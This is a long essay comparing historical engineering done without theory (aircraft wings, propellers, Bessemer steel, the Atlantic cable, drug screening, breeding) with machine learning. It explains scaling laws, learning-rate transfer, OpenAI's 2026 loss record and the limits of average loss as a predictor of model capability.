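Wilbur and Orville Wright, who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, wrote to the Smithsonian Institution in 1899 for papers on flight. They learned a formula for the lift of a wing,

L = k × V² × A × c,

where V is the speed, A is the area of the wing and k is the air's pressure on a flat plate of one square foot at one mile per hour. The lift coefficient, c, is the share of that pressure which a particular wing turns into lift. The number k bore the name of John Smeaton, the engineer who had tested Newcomen's engines, and published values ran from 0.0027 to 0.005. The Wrights took 0.005 from the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal, along with his lift coefficients.

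They designed their 1901 glider to lift itself and a pilot, 250 pounds in all, in a wind of 15 miles per hour. According to NASA, it could barely lift its own 100 pounds. Its lift was about a third of the prediction. The brothers worked out from their own flights that k was nearer 0.0033, and the modern value is 0.00326. But this correction takes only a third off the predicted lift, so the glider still produced only about half the corrected figure. They began to doubt Lilienthal's coefficients too.

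That autumn they built a wind tunnel, a square box with a fan at one end. Their balance compared the lift of a model wing directly with the force on a flat plate, so they no longer needed to know k. According to NASA, they cut between 100 and 200 model wings from sheet steel, then chose about thirty for detailed tests in which they changed one feature at a time. Lilienthal's figures proved correct for his own wing shape but useless for a very different one. The Wrights could not have explained why a wing lifts, but they deliberately designed their 1902 glider from the new data, and it overcame the faults of the earlier two. They used the same data to design the propellers of the powered aeroplane that flew in December 1903.

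Wilhelm Kutta in Germany and Nikolai Zhukovsky in Russia supplied much of the explanation between 1902 and 1906 by relating lift to circulation, a measure of how strongly the air flows around the wing as well as past it. British mathematicians preferred an account in which the flow breaks away from the wing along sharp surfaces. *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*, a history by David Bloor, follows this dispute from 1909 to 1930. According to the magazine *Flying*, manufacturers built tens of thousands of aeroplanes in the meantime without worrying about it.

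The German theory did eventually help designers. By 1918 Ludwig Prandtl had extended it to wings of limited span, and showed that lift itself causes some drag. For the best distribution of lift along the wing,

drag coefficient due to lift = (lift coefficient)² / (π × aspect ratio),

where the aspect ratio is the span divided by the average width. At the same lift coefficient, a wing with an aspect ratio of 10 has half as much of this drag as one with a ratio of 5. Engineers could now convert measurements on one shape of wing into predictions for another, which the Wrights had been unable to do with Lilienthal's table.

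### Vincenti and the knowledge engineers make for themselves

Propeller designers also worked without an adequate theory. At Stanford University, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested 125 model propellers between 1916 and 1926 for the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the American government agency that later became NASA. They varied blade shape, air speed and rotation speed. Painter (2023), in *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*, reports that aircraft engineers used the resulting catalogue for many years to match propellers to engines and airframes.

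The catalogue depended on a rule for predicting the performance of full-sized propellers from tests on models. Durand devoted one of the three parts of his first report, *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*, to this rule. Two propellers of the same shape have nearly the same efficiency if the forward speed, divided by the rate of rotation times the diameter, is the same for both. A three-foot model at 40 miles per hour can therefore stand in for a nine-foot propeller at 120 miles per hour, turning at the same rate. Engineers could also calculate a propeller's performance from wing data, but this required several corrections, and *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory* called the state of these corrections "far from satisfactory".

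Walter Vincenti made the propeller tests a central case in his 1990 book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*. Vincenti, who had run one of NACA's first supersonic wind tunnels before he became a historian, rejected the common view that engineering is applied science. Corn (2026), in *Walter G. Vincenti*, gives another of Vincenti's examples, the Britannia Bridge in Wales, where trains ran inside iron tubes with spans of 450 feet. Robert Stephenson's team had to measure how thin-walled metal structures behave under load because nobody knew. Their results later helped designers of metal aircraft.

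Vincenti's own research shows why engineers test even a good theory. In 1946 Allen Puckett calculated the drag of triangular wings at supersonic speed, treating air as if it had no friction. He found that moving a wing's thickest part forward could greatly reduce drag. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, recalls testing two such wings and finding that the one with its thickest part forward had the higher drag. To find out why, his team coated the wings with a liquid that dries faster where the air is turbulent. Air flowed smoothly over only a quarter of the wing with its thickest part forward, compared with about three-quarters of the other. Moving the thickest part forward had reduced the drag from pressure but increased the drag from friction.

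NACA's engine cowling, a streamlined metal cover for air-cooled engines, came out of the same kind of work. In 1928 it raised a test aircraft's speed from 118 to 137 miles per hour. In *Engineering Science and the Development of the NACA Low-Drag Engine Cowling*, Hansen calls it a method more than an invention, because engineers had to fit a cowling to each type of aeroplane to get the full benefit. Similarly, a developer who knew how to adapt a training recipe to each new model, and what result to expect, would have useful design knowledge even without a theory of learning.

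### Bessemer steel and the phosphorus problem

In August 1856 Henry Bessemer announced that he could make steel by blowing air through molten pig iron. The oxygen burned away carbon and silicon, and the heat from this kept the metal liquid without added fuel. Ironmasters hurried to buy licences, but most of them produced brittle metal. Bessemer later admitted that he had known very little about the metallurgy of iron.

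The cause was phosphorus. By luck, Bessemer had done his trials with iron that contained little of it, while many British ores contained a lot. The older way of making wrought iron had drawn much of the phosphorus off into the slag, so ironmasters had used the same ores without trouble. Once chemists had identified the problem, Bessemer avoided it by buying purer iron, at first from Sweden. His process then worked well, but only with a minority of Europe's ores.

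Sidney Gilchrist Thomas, a clerk at a London police court who had studied chemistry at evening classes, solved the phosphorus problem in the late 1870s. Burning phosphorus produces an acidic oxide. Bessemer's converter was lined with silica, which is also acidic and cannot bind the oxide, so the phosphorus went back into the iron. Thomas reasoned that a lining of chemically basic rock, with lime added to the iron, would bind the oxide and carry it off in the slag. His cousin Percy Gilchrist, a chemist at a Welsh ironworks, ran the trials. They struggled to make a lining that lasted, but in 1879 they demonstrated the process at full scale in Middlesbrough. It allowed steelmakers to use the huge phosphorus-rich ore fields of Lorraine, and farmers bought the slag as fertiliser.

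Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, offers a way to describe what changed between Bessemer and Thomas. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he argues that every technique rests on an "epistemic base", which is what people know about why it works. This base can be so narrow that people know only that the technique works. They can still use it, but they struggle to repair it or adapt it to new conditions, and they waste effort on improvements that better-informed people would know are impossible. Bessemer understood the burning of carbon but not the behaviour of phosphorus, so he could not foresee which ores would fail.

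Thomas's base was wider by one piece of chemistry, which was enough for him to work out what to change. He did not know why phosphorus makes steel brittle, a question for the physics of metals in the following century, but he did not need to. On Mokyr's view, the useful question about machine learning is therefore how wide its base is for a particular task. Developers may know enough to choose a learning rate for a large model but far too little to stop it from inventing references.

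### The Atlantic cable of 1858

William Thomson, who had revived Carnot's work on heat in 1848, developed a theory of undersea telegraphy before anyone laid a cable across the Atlantic. The copper core of such a cable and the sea water outside it are separated by a layer of insulation, and together they store electric charge. The core has to charge up before a signal arrives clearly at the far end. Thomson worked out in 1854 that

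delay ∝ R × C × length²,

where R is the electrical resistance of each mile of cable and C is the charge each mile stores per volt. The length is squared because a longer cable has both more resistance and more charge to store. An Atlantic cable of 2,000 miles is 80 times as long as one of 25 miles across the English Channel. If both had the same construction, the delay would be 6,400 times as long.

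Wildman Whitehouse, a surgeon who had become the Atlantic Telegraph Company's electrician, ran his own experiments and dismissed the law of squares as "a fiction of the schools". The company settled on a thin copper core before Thomson had much influence. In August 1858 the finished cable took about sixteen hours to carry a 98-word greeting from Queen Victoria to President Buchanan. Whitehouse had tried to force signals through with around 2,000 volts, and the cable failed within a few weeks. The failure was not a clean test of Thomson's theory, because bad manufacture and careless storage had probably damaged the cable before Whitehouse applied any voltage.

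The cable of 1866 had 300 pounds of copper and 400 pounds of insulation per nautical mile, compared with 107 and 261 pounds in the first cable. By Thomson's formula, these dimensions alone cut the delay by more than half. Operators also used a very sensitive detector that Thomson had invented, which let them work with weak currents. Manufacturers tested the purity of their copper. The new cable carried several words a minute.

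In this case, unlike in LeCun's examples, the theory came first, and practical men lost a cable by neglecting it. Theory mattered so much because the company couldn't afford trial and error. It had raised £350,000 for one attempt, and experience with short cables was a poor guide to a long one. Developers of large language models have a similar problem, and they use scaling laws to predict the results of expensive training runs from small ones. But they fit those laws to results, whereas Thomson derived his law from the physics of the cable, and engineers could also use it to work out which dimensions to alter.

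### Finding drugs with and without a target

For most of the twentieth century, researchers found new drugs by testing compounds on animals, tissues or cells and keeping those that had a useful effect. They did not need to know how a compound worked to use this method, which is called phenotypic screening. As molecular biology advanced, companies increasingly began by choosing a target, usually a protein involved in the disease, and looked for a molecule that would act on it. This approach, called target-based discovery, looks much more like deliberate design.

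In *How were new medicines discovered?* (2011), David Swinney and Jason Anthony traced the origins of drugs approved in the United States from 1999 to 2008. Of the 75 drugs that were the first to work in a new way, 28 came from phenotypic screening and 17 from target-based work on small molecules. Most of the other 30 were biologics, large molecules such as antibodies. But of the 164 later drugs that used an already known mechanism, 83 came from target-based work and 30 from phenotypic screening.

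*The discovery of first-in-class drugs* (2014), by Jörg Eder and colleagues, reached a different result, attributing 78 of the 113 first-in-class drugs approved from 1999 to 2013 to target-based discovery. Of another 33 found without a target in mind, 25 came from work on compounds with known effects, and only eight from testing large numbers of compounds without knowing their effects. Much of the disagreement comes from definitions. Eder and colleagues counted 33 biologics as target-based, while Swinney and Anthony put biologics in a separate group. The later study also covered five more years of approvals, which matters because target-based methods were fairly new and a drug takes a decade or more to develop.

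Both counts leave out failures, so they can't show which method succeeds more often per attempt. They do show that knowing a mechanism has not made screening obsolete. The cholesterol drug ezetimibe reached American patients in 2002, and researchers identified the protein it acts on two years later. Companies with a well-chosen target still have to run clinical trials, because a molecule may act on its target as planned and still not help the patient. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials fail.

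### Selective breeding and genetic engineering

In an essay for Goodfire, its chief scientist Tom McGrath compares today's training with selective breeding. He predicts that intentional design, which uses interpretability to control what a model learns, will improve on today's training as genetic engineering improved on breeding. The comparison suits neural networks because a breeder, like a developer, chooses among results without assembling the parts. But what breeders could do is easy to underrate.

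At the University of Illinois, researchers have selected maize for oil content since 1896. They began with plants whose kernels averaged under 5% oil, and after a hundred generations the figure was about 20%. Breeders can also predict the next step with a simple formula,

response = heritability × selection differential.

If the parents of the next generation come from stock that gives 1,000 litres of milk a year more than the herd average, and the heritability is 0.3, their daughters should average 300 litres more. Breeders can do this calculation without identifying any genes. But it does not predict side effects, and dairy breeders who selected for milk alone got less fertile cows.

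Genetic engineers can do things that breeders cannot. Since 1996 farmers have grown maize with a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to certain caterpillars, and breeders could not have introduced that gene by crossing maize plants. Engineers can also make a known change without bringing other genes along. Some beef cattle are naturally hornless, but a breeder who crosses them with dairy cattle needs many generations to recover the milk yield. The company Recombinetics edited the hornless variant into dairy cattle cells and in 2015 produced two hornless bulls. In 2019 government scientists discovered that the bulls also carried bacterial DNA left over from the editing, including genes for antibiotic resistance, which the company had missed.

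Horns depend largely on one gene, but human height is associated with some 12,000 common variants, most of which have tiny effects, according to a 2022 study of 5.4 million people by Loïc Yengo and colleagues. Crop yield is similarly complicated. *Successes and insights of an industry biotech program to enhance maize agronomic traits* (Simmons et al., 2021) describes a company's field trials of about 1,671 genes between 2000 and 2018. It lists at least 22 validated leads, little more than 1% of the genes.

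Breeders have improved such traits more by reading DNA than by editing it. Since about 2009, dairy breeders have predicted a calf's value by adding up the small effects of tens of thousands of DNA markers, which has made their progress much faster. They still select, but can now do so before a bull has any daughters to measure. If a model's honesty depends on its weights as height depends on genes, interpretability might help developers choose between training runs long before it lets them specify the outcome. McGrath expects broad traits to be among the easy ones, and says that current tools can already detect and shape a model's helpfulness or caution. Genetics cannot settle whether broad traits will be easy, because nobody knows whether they are spread as thinly through a network as height is through the genome.

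### How far the comparison with machine learning holds

People cite the famous cases because someone eventually found a theory to explain them. Nobody lists general anaesthesia, which surgeons have used since 1846 even though researchers still cannot fully explain how it removes consciousness. The order of events also depends on which theory one counts. LeCun is right that radio came before information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell had predicted electromagnetic waves about thirty years before Guglielmo Marconi sent messages with them. Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge* gives examples of both orders. Shipbuilders improved hulls for thousands of years before physicists had equations for the flow of water, while Einstein worked out general relativity long before engineers needed it for satellite navigation. A handful of such examples can prove that good engineering is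 possible without a theory, but they are not enough to estimate how often a theory arrives, or how soon.

LeCun repeated his argument in a 2019 talk, *Epistemology of Deep Learning*, in which he called inventing networks an engineering science and studying them a kind of physical science. The machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert objected in a 2023 interview with VentureBeat. He said that earlier engineers understood the underlying mechanisms because they had built on natural science. In his view, the size of a dam or a telescope does not matter because theory covers the basic dynamics, while language models are "bigger than we know how to scientifically investigate".

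Historical examples count against Gilbert here. People built dams for thousands of years before soil mechanics was a science, and the Wrights built an aeroplane without a theory of lift. Size did matter, as Marten Triewald's oversized steam engine and the Atlantic cable show. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Perhaps AI Is Modern Alchemy. And That's Not a Bad Thing* adds that AI works, while alchemists never made gold. This fairly answers the charge of alchemy, but a technology can work very well even when its makers cannot specify what they will get.

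Gilbert's objection would have been stronger if it had been about parts. Newcomen had no theory of heat, but he had a reason for every valve in his engine, and when the engine ran badly he could look for the part that was failing. Nobody assigned functions to the individual weights of a language model. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, said in May 2023 that "what we build is a process which builds the thing", in remarks that VentureBeat published. This distinguishes language models from the steam engine, the aeroplane and the cable, but much less from drugs and livestock, where people have long relied on screening and selection, with careful trials before use.

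Machine learning researchers can experiment on their systems more easily than any of these predecessors could. John Southern's indicator drew one pressure curve for each stroke of a steam engine, and Vincenti's team needed about a month to adapt the liquid coating for their wings. A developer can record a network's activity, copy the network, delete a part and run the same input again. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity. Even with complete access, researchers still have to work out which of the billions of numbers in a network matter for a given behaviour. Genetics suggests how large an obstacle complexity can be, because biologists can read a person's whole genome and still predict height only roughly.

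The engineers in the historical cases also knew what they wanted to measure. A mine owner wanted more water raised per bushel of coal, and a telegraph company wanted more words per minute. People use a language model for an unlimited range of requests, including ones its developers never thought of, and no single number measures its behaviour across all of them. Drugs are again a closer precedent than engines, since doctors give them to patients who differ from those in the trials. But a drug is approved for only a few uses, and regulators keep collecting reports of harm after approval.

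Machine learning changes faster than these older technologies did, which makes long studies less useful, but its experiments are also faster. Bessemer's customers waited 23 years for a way to remove phosphorus, and Durand and Lesley spent ten years on propellers. Their catalogue stayed useful because propellers changed slowly. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so a ten-year study of one model would describe a model nobody still used. But a researcher can train thousands of small networks in the time the Wrights needed to cut and solder their model wings. Such experiments will be most useful if they reveal regularities that hold across sizes and designs, as Durand's rule did for propellers and Thomson's law did for cables.

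## What theory can predict about training

Researchers have found at least two regularities in machine learning that hold across sizes, as Durand's rule did for propellers. One is a formula for how a language model's average error falls as developers enlarge the model and its training data. The other is a rule for adapting a small model's learning rate to a large one. Developers can use both to predict something about an expensive training run before they pay for it, but neither predicts how the finished model will behave.

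### The case for a mechanics of learning

In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues argued that such regularities are the beginnings of a scientific theory. They call it learning mechanics, because training moves a network through the space of possible weights somewhat as forces move an object through physical space. They want the theory to predict averages over many weights and examples, precisely enough that experiments could refute it. They do not want it to cover every detail, because it would then be as complex as the training it describes.

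They offer five kinds of evidence, starting with simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly. A deep linear network has several layers of weights but lacks the non-linear operations that let ordinary networks represent complicated functions. Its equations show that it learns the strongest pattern in the data first and weaker ones later. In data about living things, the split between plants and animals usually accounts for more of the variation than the split between birds and fish, so the network learns it sooner. Ordinary networks often learn simple patterns first too, but nobody has a general solution for these networks.

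Theorists also study what happens as the number of neurons in each layer goes to infinity, because they can then describe the whole population of neurons without following each one, as physicists do with the molecules of a gas. Such a network can train in two ways, depending on how its initial weights shrink as it widens. In "lazy" training, each weight barely moves. Together these movements change the output a lot, but the network forms no new features. In "rich" training, the weights move far enough for neurons to specialise. Small networks behave similarly. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduced, a network of 200 neurons trained lazily when they multiplied its output by 30 and richly when they multiplied it by 0.1.

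Two more kinds of evidence are simple empirical laws, such as scaling laws, and theories of how to set hyperparameters. The last kind of evidence is that very different networks often end up alike. Image generators with different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. As language models improve, their internal activity becomes more like that of vision models, although recent work shows that this result depends heavily on how researchers measure resemblance.

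These kinds of evidence differ greatly in value to an engineer. Deep linear networks are very different from a chatbot, and similarity between networks is no guide to training a better one. Scaling laws and hyperparameter rules matter more because developers use them on large models. Simon and colleagues admit that theory generally plays little part in daily practice, but these two are exceptions.

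### How loss falls with size and data

The fall in loss follows a power law, which, as Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains, makes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a widely used version in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

- L is the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.
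- N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A and α describe the extra loss from having a finite model, and how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- B and β do the same for finite data.

Researchers find the five constants by fitting the formula to finished training runs. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, a 2026 essay, compares the two variables, model size and amount of data, to a telescope's aperture and exposure time. Increasing either one can bring out finer detail.

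This example uses E = 1.8, A = 480, α = 0.35, B = 2,100 and β = 0.37, round numbers of about the size such fits produce. For a model with a billion weights, N^α is about 1,413, so the size term is 480/1,413 = 0.34. With 20 billion training tokens, D^β is about 6,480, so the data term is 2,100/6,480 = 0.32. The loss is 1.8 + 0.34 + 0.32 = 2.46.

Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations. A developer with a hundred times as much computation could therefore spend it in several ways:

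| Weights | Training tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.34 | 0.32 | 2.46 |
| 100 billion | 20 billion | 0.07 | 0.32 | 2.19 |
| 1 billion | 2 trillion | 0.34 | 0.06 | 2.20 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.15 | 0.14 | 2.09 |

The bottom three rows use the same amount of computation, and the balanced choice gives the lowest loss. At a loss of 2.46, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 8.5%, and at 2.09, about 12.4%. The previous hundredfold increase in computation lowered the loss by 0.37, but a further one, to 100 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens, lowers it by only 0.16.

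OpenAI accurately predicted the final loss of GPT-4, released in 2023, soon after the model's training began. Its researchers did this by fitting a scaling law to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. They could state the result in advance and had good reason to expect it, so they had achieved deliberate design for this one property.

Nobody knows why loss follows a power law. Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations, most of them about patterns in the data, but no theory reliably predicts α and β from a description of the data and the architecture. Developers have to measure them, and may have to do so again after changing the training recipe.

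### Why two early laws disagreed

The risk of relying on fitted laws became clear early. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published a law for dividing computation between model size and data. DeepMind's 2022 law, known as Chinchilla after a model its researchers trained, divided it very differently. Pearce and Song (2024) report in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that the best model size for an amount of computation C grows as C^0.73 in Kaplan's law and as C^0.50 in Chinchilla's.

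With a hundred times the computation, a developer following Kaplan would make the model 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much data, while one following Chinchilla would increase both tenfold. In the round-number formula above, Kaplan's split gives a loss of 2.11, and a balanced split reaches the same loss with about 30% less computation. DeepMind tested its own advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about as much computation.

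Pearce and Song attribute much of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's team left out the embedding weights, which turn each token into a list of numbers. These weights make up a large share of small models like the ones Kaplan's team used, but a negligible share of large models. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study under the same conditions, they got exponents close to Kaplan's.

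In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the Kaplan law by training models and then corrected it in steps. They counted the computation in the last layer, shortened the warm-up period in which the learning rate rises from zero, and tuned the optimizer (the learning rule and its settings) separately for each model size. These changes lowered the exponent from 0.84 to 0.50, in excellent agreement with Chinchilla, which suggests that the Kaplan law was partly a result of training small models badly.

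Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) refitted Chinchilla's formula in *Chinchilla scaling* and found that its published constants were also faulty. Their new constants fit the data better and agree with the results of the two other methods that Hoffmann's team had used. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of scaling-law studies, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) warn that the choice of equation, training set-up and fitting method can each change the conclusion. The evidence that loss falls smoothly with scale is much stronger than the evidence for any particular set of constants, but developers need the constants to decide how to spend a budget.

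### Setting a large model's learning rate from a small one

Developers would like to find a good learning rate by trying many values on a small model, then use that rate to train a large one. This fails under the usual way of scaling networks because the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider.

A neuron in a hidden layer, one between the input and the output, adds up one term for each neuron in the layer below. Each term is a weight times an activation. The weights are random before training, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the sum of n terms grows only as √n. Developers compensate by scaling the initial weights in proportion to 1/√n, so the sum starts at a size of about 1 for any n.

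The changes that training makes to the weights do not cancel in this way. The gradient shifts each weight in a direction that depends on the activation it multiplies, so the n changes tend to push the sum the same way. Most developers of language models have used Adam, an optimizer that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, however large or small its gradient. The effect of a step on the neuron's sum is therefore about

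change in sum ≈ n × η × typical activation,

where η is the learning rate. Suppose that a developer tunes a network of width 256, finds that η = 0.002 works best, and that a typical activation is 1. One step then changes the sum by up to 256 × 0.002 = 0.51. At width 4,096, the same learning rate would change it by up to 8.2, which would swamp a starting value of about 1. Since 4,096 is 16 times 256, the developer divides the learning rate by 16, to 0.000125, and the change is again 0.51. In general,

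hidden-layer rate at width n = rate tuned at width 256 × 256/n.

The division applies only to weights between hidden layers. An embedding gives each neuron a single number, not a sum over the width, so its learning rate can stay the same. The output layer needs a different adjustment. The full set of rules is called the maximal update parameterization, or μP, because it lets every layer change as much as possible without the changes growing out of control in wider networks. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived it from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks. According to Simon and colleagues, every way of scaling in which training neither explodes nor stalls leads to either lazy or rich training, and μP is the one that leads to rich training, in which features develop.

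In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, Yang and others trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, at several widths. The best learning rate fell as width increased under the usual scaling, but under μP the best base rate, before any division for width, stayed nearly constant. The same team tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results for a GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning used 7% as much compute as the pretraining run.

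This method is the best example of theory improving training in practice, but the theory does not fully explain why it works. The theory describes the limit of infinite width, which gives a reason to expect the best base rate to settle eventually as width grows, but developers need it to have nearly settled at the width of their small model. Real networks are also far narrower than the number of examples they train on, which the simplest infinite-width analysis does not account for. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that a few summary statistics of the network settle quickly and largely determine the best settings. Researchers only partly understand why these statistics settle so quickly. The method has been extended to networks with more layers, where two ways of scaling are stable and it is not yet clear which matters more.

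### The path that training follows

Training the one-weight network that opened this subject became unstable at any learning rate above 0.25. The network's loss has a curvature of 8, meaning that the slope changes by 8 for each unit change in the weight, and gradient descent on such a curve is unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature. A large network's loss has a different curvature in each direction, and all of these curvatures change during training. Theorists call the largest curvature the sharpness.

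In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained networks of several designs to classify small images, using the whole training set at every step (full-batch training). They found that the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered there. Crossing that threshold makes training diverge in the one-weight network, but in a real network the weights start to swing back and forth, which pushes them towards regions where the loss is less sharply curved and so restores stability.

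In 2025 Cohen and others showed that averaging out the swings in the weights leaves a smooth path, the one the weights would follow if they moved continuously downhill on the loss plus a penalty for curvature. The learning rate affects the strength of this penalty. Their equations closely matched the training of realistic networks. The learning rate influences which of many possible networks training produces, as well as how fast training proceeds, and theorists can now calculate this influence in full-batch training.

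Developers of language models train on small random batches, usually with adaptive optimizers such as Adam. Simon and colleagues say that nobody has fully extended the result to that case, and that the effect of curvature on what a network learns is still an open question. Theorists have explained a simpler rule of thumb for batch size. With plain gradient descent, a developer who makes the batch four times larger can raise the learning rate fourfold, take a quarter as many steps, and get nearly the same training run. With adaptive optimizers, the learning rate should only double.

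Theory has also contributed to new optimizers, including Shampoo, SOAP and Muon. Muon, for example, adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that a few directions do not dominate it. But according to Simon and colleagues, theory still has not explained why Adam and Muon train large language models better than plain gradient descent.

### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reported the losses of the company's pretrained models since 2022 and proposed that AI companies use this measure to compare models and agree on shared safety standards. Two days later, the evaluation organisation METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which examined thirteen models that OpenAI had tested on the same text from its own codebase. The loss fell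 by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

These figures are log-perplexities, another name for the loss in the formula above. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) illustrates the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". If that probability is 25%, the loss on this token is −ln(0.25) = 1.39. The log-perplexity is the average of these losses over all tokens in the test. A fall of 0.022 raises the typical probability of the right token by about 2%, and a fall of 0.156 raises it by about 17%.

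Under a scaling law with fixed constants, each year's fall in loss should instead be smaller than the last if computation grows by the same factor every year. But the law describes what happens when developers enlarge a model without otherwise changing how they train it. OpenAI's chart covers models with different training recipes and shows their dates, not their computation. Raschka would like to see the same chart with computation on the horizontal axis. Without that information, OpenAI's chart can't show how much of the break came from larger runs and how much from better methods, so it neither confirms nor refutes the scaling law.

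Better methods can greatly reduce the computation that training requires. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They found that newer data had cut the computation needed for a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12.0, and newer model recipes had cut it by a factor of 3.7. A scaling law fitted in 2019 would not have predicted either gain. Unlike Carnot's limit, which holds for every possible engine, a scaling law is a limit only for people who keep using the same data and recipe.

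Small experiments can also fail to reveal a better recipe. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In its hypothetical example, a method saves almost no computation in a small run but makes training four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer who tested the method only at small scale might well reject it.

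The break may have an ordinary explanation. On the forum LessWrong, gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used spare computing power. If so, the steep fall was partly delayed, and it looks more dramatic because the years before it were slow. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the chart is an artefact of measurement. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Critics also worry that the company may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which would alter the average even if the predictions were equally good. But that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could not explain a break in 2026.

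### What an average leaves out

Even with a perfect forecast of loss, we could predict little about what a model can do. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the later model was far more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but they scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

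In 2026 the fall in loss sped up sharply, but two broad capability indices showed no similar acceleration. METR's possible explanation, reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that predicts single tokens better might not be correspondingly better at working through a long problem. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

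Specific habits are even harder to see in an average loss. Suppose one token in every 100,000 decides whether a model admits that it doesn't know something, and a change in training cuts the probability of the honest token from 90% to 10%. The loss on that token rises by ln(9), or about 2.2, but the average loss rises by only 0.000022. That is a thousandth of the yearly improvement in OpenAI's slow period, and no scaling law is accurate enough to detect it, so a forecast of loss can look correct despite a large change in behaviour.

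A model can have a high loss and still be very capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine such a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, and because −ln(0) is infinite, its average loss is infinite. They use the example to show that a company could evade a limit on loss, but it also shows that loss only weakly constrains what a model can do.

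Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. This is probably too sweeping if taken literally, since some researchers did forecast scores on particular benchmarks. But nobody has a formula for deriving a model's abilities from its loss, let alone its habits or aims, and released models have repeatedly surprised their makers. Hyperparameter transfer has the same limitation, because it gives a learning rate at which training will go well but doesn't predict what the model will learn from the data.

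### What sceptics say

Simon and colleagues address several objections, including that AI may build the theory before people do. Some sceptics say that capable people have looked for a theory of deep learning for decades and would have found it by now. Simon and colleagues answer that large, successful networks are recent, that researchers can test ideas on them quickly, that many more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences also took decades to develop. These points explain past failure but don't show that the future will be different. However, Simon and colleagues also make a forecast that can be checked, listing ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within a decade, including how to calculate scaling exponents before any training.

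Others say that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of networks. Simon and colleagues answer that it needs both, because a network learns by exploiting patterns in its data. The objection is stronger than this answer suggests, because most proposed explanations of the scaling exponents refer to the data, and in the experiments by Patel and Han, better data saved more than three times as much computation as better models. Yet theorists describe data less well than any other part of the system. They know some general facts, such as that word frequencies follow a power law, but a developer cannot use these to decide which documents to add or remove.

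Sceptics also complain that a theory of weights and gradients is too detailed to explain how a model behaves, which is what people care about. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's personality and goals to psychology, and they place their own work farthest from psychology. They hope to give interpretability firmer foundations, such as an exact definition of a feature. If they are right, learning mechanics could contribute to the deliberate design of behaviour only indirectly, and only if interpretability researchers can connect the two.

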